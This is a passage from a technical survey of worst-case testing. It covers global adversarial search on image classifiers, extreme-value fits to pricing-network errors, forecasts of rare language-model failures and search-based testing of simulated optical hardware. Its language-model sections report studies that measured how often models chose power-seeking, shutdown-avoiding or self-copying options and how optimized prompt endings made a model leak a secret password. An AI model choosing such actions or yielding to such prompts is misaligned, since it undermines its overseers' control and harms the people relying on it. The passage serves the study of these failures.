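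The two q terms are rarely equal, and in 784 dimensions they can outweigh the losses. Suppose the current Δ matches the gradient's signs in 745 pixels, the candidate's Δ matches them in 750, and the signs are the same at both pairs. The ratio q(v | w)/q(w | v) then contains the factor (0.05/0.95)⁵, or 4 × 10^−7, so the walk would almost certainly reject the candidate. The formula also blocks the first move after the warm-up if the G-PGD pair differs by less than ε in even one pixel, because the proposal distribution can never produce such a pair, which makes q(v | w) zero. Hu and colleagues report that the loss rises rapidly after the warm-up, so their program probably handled these terms differently from the published formula. They don't report acceptance rates, which would have shown whether it did.

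**The best of 59.** The acceptance formula treats the candidate as a single draw from q. Let F_v(l) be the probability that one proposal from v has a loss below l. For w to become the candidate, the 58 other proposals must all have lower losses, so the density of proposing w is 59 · q(w | v) · F_v(D(w))^58. The correct acceptance ratio therefore has the additional factor

[ F_w(D(v)) / F_v(D(w)) ]^58.

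Suppose 95% of the proposals from v have a loss below D(w), and half of the proposals from w have a loss below D(v). The factor is (0.5/0.95)^58, or about 7 × 10^−17. A walk that kept the best-of-59 rule and corrected for it would hardly ever make such a move.

Statisticians have a method that draws several proposals per round and still samples the intended distribution. Liu, Liang and Wong published it in 2000 as multiple-try Metropolis, and *Paired-move multiple-try stochastic search for Bayesian variable selection* (2016) lists its steps. The walk draws M proposals from the current point and selects one at random, with a probability proportional to a weight. The weight is the target density at the proposal times the density of proposing the current point from there. The walk then draws M − 1 new proposals from the selected point and adds the current point as the last member of this backward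 set. It accepts the selected point with probability

min{ 1, (sum of the forward weights) / (sum of the backward weights) }.

If the forward weights sum to 6 and the backward weights to 8, the acceptance probability is 0.75. *A general perspective on the Metropolis-Hastings kernel* (2020) explicitly includes the probability of selecting each proposal in the acceptance ratio, whereas GEVMCMC omits it. The general form in *Mad Props* (2026) allows any positive weight function, so a tester could choose one steep enough to select the best pair nearly every time. With 59 proposals, the correction requires another 58 evaluations of pairs per round, and a steep weight function may still lead to many rejections.

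GEVMCMC refits the GEV distribution in every round, but the balance argument for Metropolis–Hastings assumes a fixed target. The k largest losses can only rise as the history grows, so the fitted distribution tends to shift upward and move the walk toward higher losses. This helps the search, but the walk has no fixed distribution to converge to.

Extreme value theory gives little support for the fit, because the k largest losses in the history are not maxima of independent blocks. The earliest losses come from an optimizer, and the later ones cluster around the pairs that the walk has visited. Even for independent draws, the values above a high threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution rather than a GEV. If the 59 pairs came from one fixed distribution in every round, the best loss of each block would already approximately follow a GEV distribution, and the acceptance step would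 be unnecessary.

GEVMCMC is therefore a guided search, and its losses are not a sample from a known distribution. Hu and colleagues use the fitted GEV only to accept or reject pairs. They report neither an endpoint estimate nor a confidence interval, and the fit would not justify either. They also do not compare GEVMCMC with a version with a simpler acceptance rule, so it is unclear whether the GEV adds anything to the gradient-guided proposals and the choice of the best of 59.

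The published algorithm records only the walk's current pair. If it rejects a candidate with the largest loss so far, that loss enters the GEV fit but the pair is not saved. A tester who wants the best witness can avoid this by storing every evaluated pair whose loss sets a new record.

### Results on four networks

Hu and colleagues tested a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 99.43% accuracy, and a VGG16 network for CIFAR, with 94.25%. Because a global search leaves the region of natural images, they added an eleventh class, "meaningless", and trained the networks to assign random noise to it, using 6,000 noise images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR. They then made a second version of each network by adversarial training, which continues the training on images altered by a local PGD attack.

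The ℓ∞ distance limit was 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR. Each global method ran for 100 rounds from 100 test images and, separately, from 100 noise images, with each image paired with a slightly perturbed copy of itself. This gave 10,000 pairs in each of eight settings. The table shows the maximum loss followed by the average loss, with the highest maximum in each row in bold.

| Network and starting images | G-FGSM | G-IFGSM | G-PGD | GEVMCMC |
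|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test images | 23.40 / 10.78 | 22.21 / 9.19 | 20.44 / 10.18 | **24.93** / 14.91 |
| MNIST, noise | **20.04** / 9.62 | 12.05 / 5.94 | 11.94 / 6.58 | 19.98 / 12.67 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, test images | 17.79 / 8.19 | 14.25 / 7.84 | 18.08 / 8.61 | **18.28** / 9.91 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained, noise | 19.09 / 7.63 | 17.81 / 11.43 | **19.59** / 12.07 | 18.06 / 12.04 |
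| CIFAR, test images | 12.75 / 8.72 | 12.90 / 11.02 | **13.55** / 11.30 | 13.18 / 8.94 |
| CIFAR, noise | **11.10** / 5.48 | 10.76 / 6.45 | 11.02 / 6.70 | 11.02 / 7.18 |
| CIFAR, adversarially trained, test images | 9.62 / 4.11 | 9.83 / 4.60 | 10.54 / 4.77 | **10.89** / 5.47 |
| CIFAR, adversarially trained, noise | 6.57 / 2.52 | **6.99** / 2.94 | 6.97 / 3.03 | 6.66 / 3.67 |

The largest loss in the table is 24.93. Given x₁, the network therefore assigns x₂'s label a probability of e^(−24.93), or about 1.5 × 10^−11, even though no pixel differs by more than 0.1 between the two images.

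GEVMCMC has the highest average loss in six of the eight settings but the highest maximum in only three. Hu and colleagues also compared the pairs each method reached after its 100th round. GEVMCMC's final pair had a higher loss than G-PGD's in 97 of 100 runs on the ordinary MNIST network with test images, but in only 12 of 100 on the ordinary CIFAR network with test images. They name the CIFAR case as the only one in which another method did better, which is fair for the averages and the final pairs but not for the maxima. The average matters more to a tester who runs a search once, but the maximum matters more for S(ε) because the best witness gives the highest lower bound.

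The averages also include earlier and weaker pairs. The algorithm adds the warm-up pairs to its output, so 10% of the MNIST rounds and 30% of the CIFAR rounds credited to GEVMCMC are G-PGD rounds. Successive pairs in a run resemble one another, so the 10,000 pairs are much less informative than 10,000 independent trials.

The methods also differ in the amount of computation per round. G-PGD computes 60 gradients, 30 for each image. GEVMCMC evaluates 59 pairs but computes gradients only at the current pair and at the candidate, where the gradient is used in the reverse proposal term. G-FGSM computes only two gradients, yet it found the highest maximum in two settings. On the ordinary MNIST network with noise images, it reached a loss of 20.04, while G-PGD reached 11.94.

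All these searches are global in that they can leave the neighbourhood of the starting image, but their results depend heavily on where they start. The largest possible loss depends only on the network, so a search that covered all of Ω would find the same maximum from test images and from noise. On the ordinary MNIST network, the largest loss GEVMCMC found was 24.93 from test images and 19.98 from noise. On the adversarially trained CIFAR network, it was 10.89 from test images and 6.66 from noise. The runs from noise missed the much larger losses found from test images, and the runs from test images may have missed larger ones too.

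### Every classifier has such pairs

Hu and colleagues also report the attack rate, which is the share of pairs with different labels. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, local PGD changed the label of 3.88% of the test images, while 99.38% of the GEVMCMC pairs had different labels. They conclude that training against local attacks gives little or no defence against global ones.

But a global search should succeed almost every time, because every classifier that uses two labels on a connected domain has such pairs, however small ε is. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this along the straight line between two inputs with different labels, and conclude that no such classifier is globally robust for any ε. They extend the result to discrete features when ε is at least the step between neighbouring values. For 8-bit pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, that step is 0.0039, which is below both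 limits that Hu and colleagues used.

The proof also leads to an attack that needs no gradients. The tester takes two test images with different predicted labels and evaluates the image halfway between them. Its label differs from that of at least one of the two, so the tester keeps a half of the line whose endpoints have different labels and repeats. Two images differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so four halvings bring the endpoints within 0.0625 of each other, and eight bring them within 0.0039. This procedure has an attack rate of 100% on all four networks.

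The local and global attack rates therefore measure different things. In the one-feature example, the training point closest to the boundary, 0.7, is 0.0054 away from it. With ε = 0.005, a local test finds no label change at the five training points, which shows that none of them is within 0.005 of the boundary. A global search finds a label change at the boundary, but this shows only that a boundary exists.

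Because the attack rate is nearly the same for every classifier, only the size of the loss can distinguish them. If a sigmoid turns the score into the probability of class 1 for the earlier pair at 0.6 and 0.7, the loss of the first input against the label of the second is 0.74, barely above the minimum of 0.69 for two different labels. Multiplying the score by 100 leaves every label, and therefore the attack rate, unchanged, but raises the loss to 8.8. The probability of class 1 now rises from 0.00015 to 0.62 between the two inputs, whereas it hardly changed before the scaling.

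Adversarial training helped by this measure. GEVMCMC's average loss from test images fell from 14.91 to 9.91 on MNIST and from 8.94 to 5.47 on CIFAR. Its average loss from noise fell from 7.18 to 3.67 on CIFAR but only from 12.67 to 12.04 on MNIST. G-PGD's average loss from noise on MNIST rose from 6.58 to 12.07. Part of the decline may reflect lower confidence, because a network with smaller scores everywhere also has smaller losses. Even so, the results do not support the conclusion that the training gave little or no protection, at least for CIFAR.

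Izza and Marques-Silva regard limits on the size of the output change as uninteresting for classifiers, since a small change in the scores can still switch the label. This concern is valid for an input close to a decision boundary, but a criterion that every classifier fails is useless for comparing networks.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) changes the definition so that a useful classifier can meet it, by letting the network abstain. A network is then globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, not counting abstentions, so a strip of abstention at least ε wide must separate the classes. The paper's networks abstain wherever a proven slope limit cannot rule out a change of label. On MNIST, with ε = 1.58 in the ℓ2 norm, one of these networks gave a correct label with a proof of robustness for 63% of the test images.

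Hu and colleagues count a pair with the labels "8" and "meaningless" as a successful attack, so their "meaningless" class does not play this role. Hu's dissertation, *Machine Learning Techniques for Rare Failure Detection in Analog and Mixed-Signal Verification* (2021), shows twelve pairs that GEVMCMC found, with their labels. Three include "meaningless". The other nine have two real labels, such as "3" and "4" or "airplane" and "truck", and would also violate the definition of Leino and colleagues.

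Some definitions instead apply only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, as in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), or only to meaningful inputs, as in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which a later section covers. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls for further work on a precise one.

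### What a found pair proves

A pair with a large loss proves that a boundary exists and also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the margin between two classes. Let a be the network's label for x₁ and b its label for x₂. With eleven classes, the cross-entropy exceeds the margin f_a(x₁) − f_b(x₁) by at most ln 11, or 2.40. For the pair with a loss of 24.93, the margin at x₁ is therefore at least 22.5. At x₂ it is zero or negative, because b has the highest score there. The margin changes by at least 22.5 between images that are at most 0.1 apart, so its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is at least 225. Any lower estimate of this constant over the whole domain must be wrong. For the ordinary CIFAR network, G-PGD's best loss of 13.55, for images at most 0.005 apart, gives a lower bound of 2,230.

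The loss depends on the probabilities at x₁ but only on the label at x₂, so it does not show that the network is confident about both images. x₂ may lie just across the boundary. In the one-feature example with the steeper score, the loss is 8.8 when computed from the first input's probabilities and the second input's label, but only 0.98 with the inputs swapped. A tester who wants two confident and contradictory answers can compute the loss in both directions and maximize the smaller value.

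Whether a pair the search finds matters in practice also depends on what the images show. Hu and colleagues describe one run that started from noise and ended at a pair that people may recognize as an 8, although the network classified one of the two images as meaningless. Such a pair reveals a mistake on a recognizable digit that a local attack on the test set could not have found. Pairs of noise-like images that the network labels as different objects matter less, unless such inputs occur in use.

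Hu's dissertation explains why a search for witnesses can be worthwhile even without a failure rate. It mainly concerns testing electronic circuits in which fewer than one part in a million may fail. At that rate, plain random sampling needs about a million simulations to find one failure. More refined sampling methods can estimate the rate with fewer simulations, but Hu argues that they need a first failure to determine where to sample. One chapter covers GEVMCMC, with the same experiments on images. Hu searches for circuit failures with other methods, mainly Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next simulation.

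Circuits usually have continuous outputs, so the objection about decision boundaries would not apply to a pair search on them. But the search would need a different gradient for Δ, because the published one works only when x₂ enters the loss through its label.

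## Forecasting the largest value among future random inputs

Random draws may never come near the maximum of a function, but they can help with the easier problem of forecasting the largest value among the next n draws from the same source. This may be the relevant problem for a bank that will price a million contracts with a network, or for a company whose language model will answer a billion prompts.

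Let Q(n) be the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. The largest of n draws usually falls near Q(n), and it exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. All n draws stay below Q(19.5n) with 95% probability. The endpoint of the distribution is the limit of Q(n) as n goes to infinity.

The problem is much easier for finite n, as the function g on the unit ball in 784 dimensions shows. One draw in a million exceeds 0.0346. An exponential distribution with the same mean as g gives 0.0352 for this level, only 2% too high, even though that distribution has no endpoint. The forecast is equally good for h, because the next million draws will also miss its hidden cone.

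### Pricing errors of an option network

Junike and Oesting apply tail fits to a network that prices American put options, which give the holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price at any time until the contract ends. The usual pricing method, a binomial tree, works through the possible upward and downward moves of the stock price and is too slow for high-frequency trading. Junike and Oesting therefore trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on 100,000 prices from such a tree. Its five inputs are the fixed selling price, the time until the contract ends, the interest rate, the dividend yield and the volatility of the stock.

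E is the absolute difference between the tree's price and the network's price for a contract drawn uniformly at random from the test range. E is an error at a single input, while S(ε) concerns the change in output between two inputs, but the same statistical methods apply to both.

Write e₁ ≥ e₂ ≥ … ≥ e_N for the errors on a test set, sorted from the largest. The threshold u is e_(k+1), so that k errors lie above it. With N = 100,000 and k = 270, u is about 0.33 US cents. Junike and Oesting chose this value because prices are usually rounded to whole cents. Above the threshold they use the generalized Pareto law, written in terms of its endpoint x*:

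P(E > x) ≈ (k/N) · [1 − (x − u)/(x* − u)]^(−1/ξ), for x between u and x*.

The fit needs estimates of x* and ξ. The endpoint estimate is the one that an earlier section described in words:

x̂* = e₁ + e_(k+1) − Σ w_i e_(k+1+i), with w_i = log(1 + 1/(k + i)) / log 2,

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. The weights w_i add up to 1. With k = 270, the estimate depends on the largest error and those ranked 271 to 540, but not on those in between.

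The shape estimator is new. If x* were known, maximum likelihood would have a simple solution. Let s_j = (x* − e_j)/(x* − u) be the remaining distance to the endpoint as a share of the distance from the threshold, and let α = −1/ξ. The log-likelihood is then, up to a constant,

k log α + (α − 1) Σ log s_j,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ log s_j, with j from 1 to k.

Every s_j lies between 0 and 1, so every logarithm is negative, and so is ξ̂. For example, if k = 2 and the four largest errors are 10, 9, 8 and 7, the weights are 0.585 and 0.415, and the weighted average of 8 and 7 is 7.585. The endpoint estimate is then 10 + 8 − 7.585 = 10.415. The two ratios are 0.172 and 0.586, and the mean of their logarithms gives ξ̂ = −1.15.

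Junike and Oesting prove that ξ̂ converges to the true shape as the test set grows if the formula uses the true endpoint. In practice they use the estimate x̂* instead, which the theorem does not cover.

### A hundred test sets

To check the method, Junike and Oesting drew 100 independent test sets of 100,000 contracts each, fitted the tail on each set and compared the results with the observed frequencies in all 10 million contracts. On a single test set, the estimated probability of an error above 0.33 cents was 0.26% ± 0.03, and the true value was 0.25%. Errors above that threshold exceeded it by 0.03 cents on average, both in the fit and in the pooled data.

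At the threshold of 0.33 cents, the formula returns the share of errors above it, so the agreement there is not evidence for the tail fit. Plain counting in a sample of 100,000 also has an error of about ±0.03 percentage points at two standard deviations. Higher levels test the fit better, and there it remained accurate down to exceedance probabilities of about 0.01%. At smaller probabilities it was unreliable, which Junike and Oesting attribute to uncertainty about the endpoint.

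Even the 0.01% level lies within the range of the data, since about ten errors in each test set exceed it. Estimating the probability by counting those ten has a standard error of roughly 32%, so a good fit can improve on counting. But forecasting the largest error among the next 100,000 contracts depends on the 0.001% level, which is already in the unreliable range.

Two hypothetical tails show why the forecast can lose accuracy so abruptly. Both have a threshold of 0.33 cents, an exceedance probability of 0.27% and a mean excess of 0.03 cents. The mean excess under the generalized Pareto law is (x* − u)/(1 − 1/ξ), so a shape of −0.2 implies an endpoint of 0.51 cents and a shape of −0.1 implies an endpoint of 0.66 cents. The error exceeded with probability 0.01% is 0.417 cents for the first tail and 0.423 cents for the second, and few data sets could distinguish the two. But an error above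 0.50 cents occurs once in 700 million contracts under the first tail and once in 520,000 under the second.

Underestimating the endpoint causes a worse error, because the formula then gives zero probability to any value above the estimate. In the earlier example of g in 784 dimensions, the estimate is typically 0.019, but about one draw in 2,000 exceeds that value.

Junike and Oesting also compare the fit with Markov's inequality, which requires no assumption about the tail and bounds P(E > x) by the mean of E^m divided by x^m for any positive m. For another published pricing network, with a mean squared error of 1.65 × 10^−8 in squared dollars, the inequality with m = 2 limits the probability of an error above a third of a cent to 0.15%. On the put options, such bounds were far above the true probabilities, though using the fourth power instead of the second tightened them. A bound calculated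 this way can also be too low, because the tester estimates the mean of E^m from the same sample, which may have missed a rare large error.

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) use the same endpoint estimator in *Extreme Binary Classification* to set decision thresholds for tasks such as cancer screening. The simplest threshold that misses no known case is the most extreme score among those cases, and they move it further out to allow for future cases. They prefer this estimator to fitting a shape parameter because shape estimates can be unstable in small samples. They call their analysis an optimistic scenario because it assumes that the tail approaches the generalized Pareto law quickly, which a lognormal tail does not.

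### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A language model usually samples its answers at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures how close each query comes to causing a failure by its elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. p can be 0.0001 for one query and 0.01 for another even if neither produces the behaviour in a test.

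The method converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1. It then assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores of the evaluation set. Setting the left side to log(1/n) gives the forecast Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a. The published formula reverses the sign of b. The corresponding elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

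The table shows an invented example in which the score rises by 0.4 each time queries become ten times rarer. The first two rows can be measured with an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, and the others are forecasts.

| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.4 | 0.00002 |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | −1.2 | 0.036 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.8 | 0.11 |

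The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the score rose by 0.3 per factor of ten beyond the evaluation set, the probability for one query in 100,000 would be 0.017. If it rose by 0.5, the probability would be 0.066.

Fitting a straight line fixes the shape parameter ξ of the score's tail at 0, the Gumbel type in extreme value theory. Junike and Oesting instead force ξ to be negative. Fixing ξ at 0 avoids estimating it from ten values, but biases the forecast whenever the true tail curves away from the line. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with scaling laws for training language models, but mainly by how well the forecasts work.

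### Errors on held-out queries

The first group of tests covered misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit harmful instructions. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Anthropic models would answer with a particular harmful sentence, or would produce that sentence's key word when given its opening. A single pass through the model gives either probability exactly. The second group covered misaligned actions. The inputs were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application, and p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option in a two-choice question about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

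The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 inputs, and most forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000 other inputs from the same source. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of 10. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast quantity | Line through top ten | Baseline |
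|---|---|---|
| Misuse, highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, share of prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The baseline does worst on the shares because it describes the bulk of the queries, which gives little information about the rarest ones. The errors in the fourth row are very small partly because the task has only two options, so the highest probability is often large and leaves little room for error on this scale.

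An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the misuse forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average factor of at least 2,500. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally fails badly. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error, which fell from 2.15 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.29 with 1,000 in forecasts for 10,000 later queries.

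The direction of an error also matters because underestimates miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes penalties that can differ for the two. The tail line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

A particular sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5. Reusing the highest probability from the evaluation set had an average error of 0.47, a factor of 3. When that highest probability was below 0.5 but a later query exceeded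 0.5, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 in three-quarters of cases.

When harmful answers are rare, estimating their probability takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use 10 to 20 times fewer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. They also predict how likely the worst of n unseen queries is to elicit a harmful answer, without fitting a tail distribution. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries that elicit a harmful answer with probability at most τ, the estimated chance that the worst query's probability exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n.

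This formula cannot predict a value above the highest one observed, because F(τ) equals 1 for every τ above that value. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% to serve as later queries, so the highest value overall falls among the later queries in 70% of such splits. They report good agreement, but the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, so for most later queries the evaluation set contained rewordings of the same original.

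### Where the line goes wrong

Jones and colleagues say their forecasts require that later queries resemble the evaluation queries and that the evaluation set be large enough for its ten highest scores to show how the extreme tail behaves. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse what happens when these conditions fail and distinguish three sources of error.

The first source of error is noise in the top ten scores, which affects every model. It makes the forecast too high on average, because the method treats the highest scores as slightly more common than they are. For an exactly straight tail and a forecast for ten times as many queries, the average bias equals the rise in score from multiplying the number of queries by about another 2.2.

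The second is curvature. If the tail is heavier than the line assumes, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high. A score with a finite endpoint is an extreme case of a lighter tail, since the line continues past that endpoint. In a test with a uniform variable between 0 and 1, extrapolating from 5,000 draws to 50,000 gave an average forecast of about 1.002, which is an impossible value. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the same problem caused overestimates for three scores on real prompts, but a check with different sample sizes did not confirm this.

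**A rare kind of input.** The third error arises when the later inputs include a dangerous kind that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts had endings that a search algorithm had optimized against the model. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, whereas a set of 891 almost always contains at least one. When the sample has none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and its forecast is too low. The hidden cone is a geometric version of the same problem, except that in the password case the later sample is large enough to include the rare inputs.

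Underestimation also occurs without such a construction. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast from 44 evaluation prompts was too low for at least one number of later prompts. At the number where the forecast was worst for each model, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. Larger evaluation sets might give better forecasts, since the smallest that Jones and colleagues used was more than twice this size.

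Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest probability of a leak. In their first runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts also improved, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. Gentler training kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

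### Inputs that someone chooses

These forecasts assume that the next input is another random draw. A tester could apply either tail fit to the output changes of random pairs at most ε apart to forecast the changes for future random pairs. The forecast would not bound S(ε), because an attacker does not have to draw pairs at random. On g, five gradient steps found a larger change than any practical number of random draws would. The next section describes a network on which a search found a value above a tail fit's estimate.

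The password game shows the effect on a language model. Prompts from the mildest family of attacks never had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing a password, while prompts with optimized endings had more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest family and the later prompts came from the others, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the root-mean-square error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 powers of ten. Only four of the 891 later prompts had optimized endings, so part of this increase may come from the other families.

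Both 2025 studies also draw an entirely new input each time, a contract in Junike and Oesting and a query in Jones and colleagues, so neither measures how much the output changes between two similar inputs. Angell and colleagues come closer by rewording requests. For one harmful request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst of 25 rewordings. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not the result of a search, so the largest change over all paraphrases may be greater.

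Jones and colleagues point out that searching has drawbacks too, because an optimizer can get stuck at a local maximum and miss failures, or find queries so unusual that no user would send them. The second drawback matters little if an attacker can run the same search.

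## Random testing against search in a simulated optical network

In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the worst of a set of random trials comes close to the worst case. On 120 trained networks, they compared the largest error among random trials with the largest error that a search could find. The results address the underlying sampling problem of how far the largest of n random values falls short of the maximum over a bounded set. They do not measure S(ε) or robustness to altered inputs, because the study varied 32 settings of the hardware on which the network runs and left the inputs unchanged.

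### A network built from lenses

The networks are Fourier neural operators, which learn to predict the solution of a physical equation from a description of the problem. Each of the four layers splits its input into spatial frequencies, multiplies each frequency by a learned weight and recombines the results. An optical processor can do this with one lens that separates the frequencies, a patterned mask that weights them, and a second lens that recombines them. Such processors could be fast and use little energy, but no two copies would be exactly alike. Roy and colleagues simulated the processors rather than building them.

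Each layer has eight settings that a manufacturer can control only within a tolerance. Five describe the alignment: the shift of the mask in two directions, the focus, and the tilt in two directions. The other three are the crosstalk (blur between neighbouring mask pixels), the extinction ratio (the contrast between the mask's brightest and darkest states) and the phase of a reference beam. A device is one combination of the 32 settings across the layers, together with small random errors in the mask's individual pixels and light paths. The main comparison keeps these errors the same for every device. If each setting is scaled to run from −1 to 1 across its tolerance, the permitted devices fill a 32-dimensional cube.

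A device's error is the relative ℓ2 difference between the network's predictions and the true solutions, averaged over test samples. The four tasks are predicting the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (Darcy flow), the swirl of a moving fluid (Navier–Stokes), the flow in a cavity with a moving lid, and the flow in a heat-exchanger tube. For each task, Roy and colleagues used six training methods with five random seeds each, which produced 120 networks in total. Five of the methods, which account for 100 of the networks, train on devices drawn at random from the cube. The sixth keeps all 32 settings at the centre and varies only the small errors.

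### How far random testing fell short

For random testing, Roy and colleagues drew 1,000 devices uniformly from the cube. Their search picked the device with the highest error on 64 test samples, and they scored that device on held-out samples. For the random devices, they took the highest held-out score, which slightly favours random testing.

In all 120 networks, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times the worst of the first 200 random devices, with a median of 1.79. Compared with the worst of all 1,000, it was still 1.06 to 2.71 times as large, with a median of 1.63. By the zero-hits rule, the probability that a random device reaches the error found by the search is at most 0.37% in each network, but this does not limit how large the error can be.

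The search combined five methods. Differential evolution keeps a population of devices and creates new candidates from the differences between its members. CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and adapts the distribution's shape to the best ones. Two other methods try corners of the cube, one at random and the other by flipping one setting at a time. The fifth is PGD, applied to the 32 settings instead of to pixels.

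PGD needed by far the least computation. For networks trained on random devices, a single run of 30 steps from near the centre of the cube reached 97% to 100% of the highest error found by any method on three of the four tasks. No single method was best for the moving-lid cavity. Flipping one setting at a time found the worst device for 13 of the 20 networks trained only on the small errors.

A simplified model shows why random sampling does so badly here. Suppose the error is a sum of separate contributions from the 32 settings,

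e(z) = e₀ + g₁z₁ + … + g₃₂z₃₂,

where each z_j is uniform between −1 and 1 and all slopes g_j have the same size. The worst device has every setting at its bad extreme. Its error lies √(3 × 32) = 9.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 1,000 random devices typically lies about 3.2 above it and the largest of 100,000 about 4.4. A random device lands within 0.1 of the worst corner in every coordinate with probability 0.05^32, or about 2 × 10^−42. PGD moves all 32 settings in the right direction at once, so steps of 0.25 take it from the centre to the corner in four steps.

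In this model, the worst device is about 3.0 times as far above the mean as the worst of 1,000 random devices. Roy and colleagues give a ratio of 2.64 because they use an approximation that overstates the random maximum. The measured ratio was between 2.0 and 5.4 for the networks trained on random devices. Unequal slopes would lower the model's ratio, so the highest measured ratios suggest that some settings reinforce one another.

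The gap between search and random testing also narrowed when there were fewer settings. When all four layers had to share the same eight settings, the largest error found by search exceeded the worst of 200 random devices by only 7% to 44%. On Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes, search found an error within 2% of the earlier one, and the gap narrowed because random devices came closer to it. Sharing the settings also changes which devices are possible, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of having fewer settings.

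### Equal budgets and fresh errors

The full search used 16,256 evaluations per network, so part of its advantage might have come from using more evaluations. Roy and colleagues therefore gave simpler samplers the same number of evaluations on 24 networks, one for each combination of task and training method. The table shows the ratio of the error found by the search to the error of the device each sampler selected.

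| Sampler | Range over 24 networks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random devices | 1.21–2.26 | 1.53 |
| Sobol sequence | 1.19–2.16 | 1.50 |
| Random corners of the cube | 1.00–1.90 | 1.16 |

The Sobol sequence made almost no difference, as expected in 32 dimensions. Random corners did much better, and in eight networks they came within 10% of the error found by search. They also need no gradients, which makes them a useful first test for hardware without a differentiable simulator.

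Testing only corners misses the worst device when it lies elsewhere. In the networks that Roy and colleagues examined for Darcy flow, Navier–Stokes and the heat exchanger, the worst device found had the least crosstalk and the lowest extinction ratio in every layer, but almost all of its mask shifts were close to zero, so its masks were sharp and well aligned. The networks may have adapted to the blur in their training devices, though the experiments do not establish this. An engineer who tested only the most degraded hardware would have missed these devices.

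The result was slightly weaker when the small errors varied too. Roy and colleagues took the 32 settings that the search had found, combined them with 20 fresh draws of the small errors and averaged the 20 results. They also added detection noise and rounded signals to a limited number of bits. The average exceeded the worst result from 200 random devices, each with its own small errors, in 116 of the 120 networks.

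All four exceptions are networks trained on the cavity task with a method that includes devices found by a short gradient search. In these networks, the small errors mattered about as much as the 32 settings. The comparison is also demanding because it sets the average of 20 fresh draws against the maximum of 200 random devices. In all four networks, the worst draw had a larger error than the worst random device. For example, one network had an average error of 1.00% and a worst draw of 1.65%, compared with a random maximum of 1.49%.

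### A threshold that random testing missed

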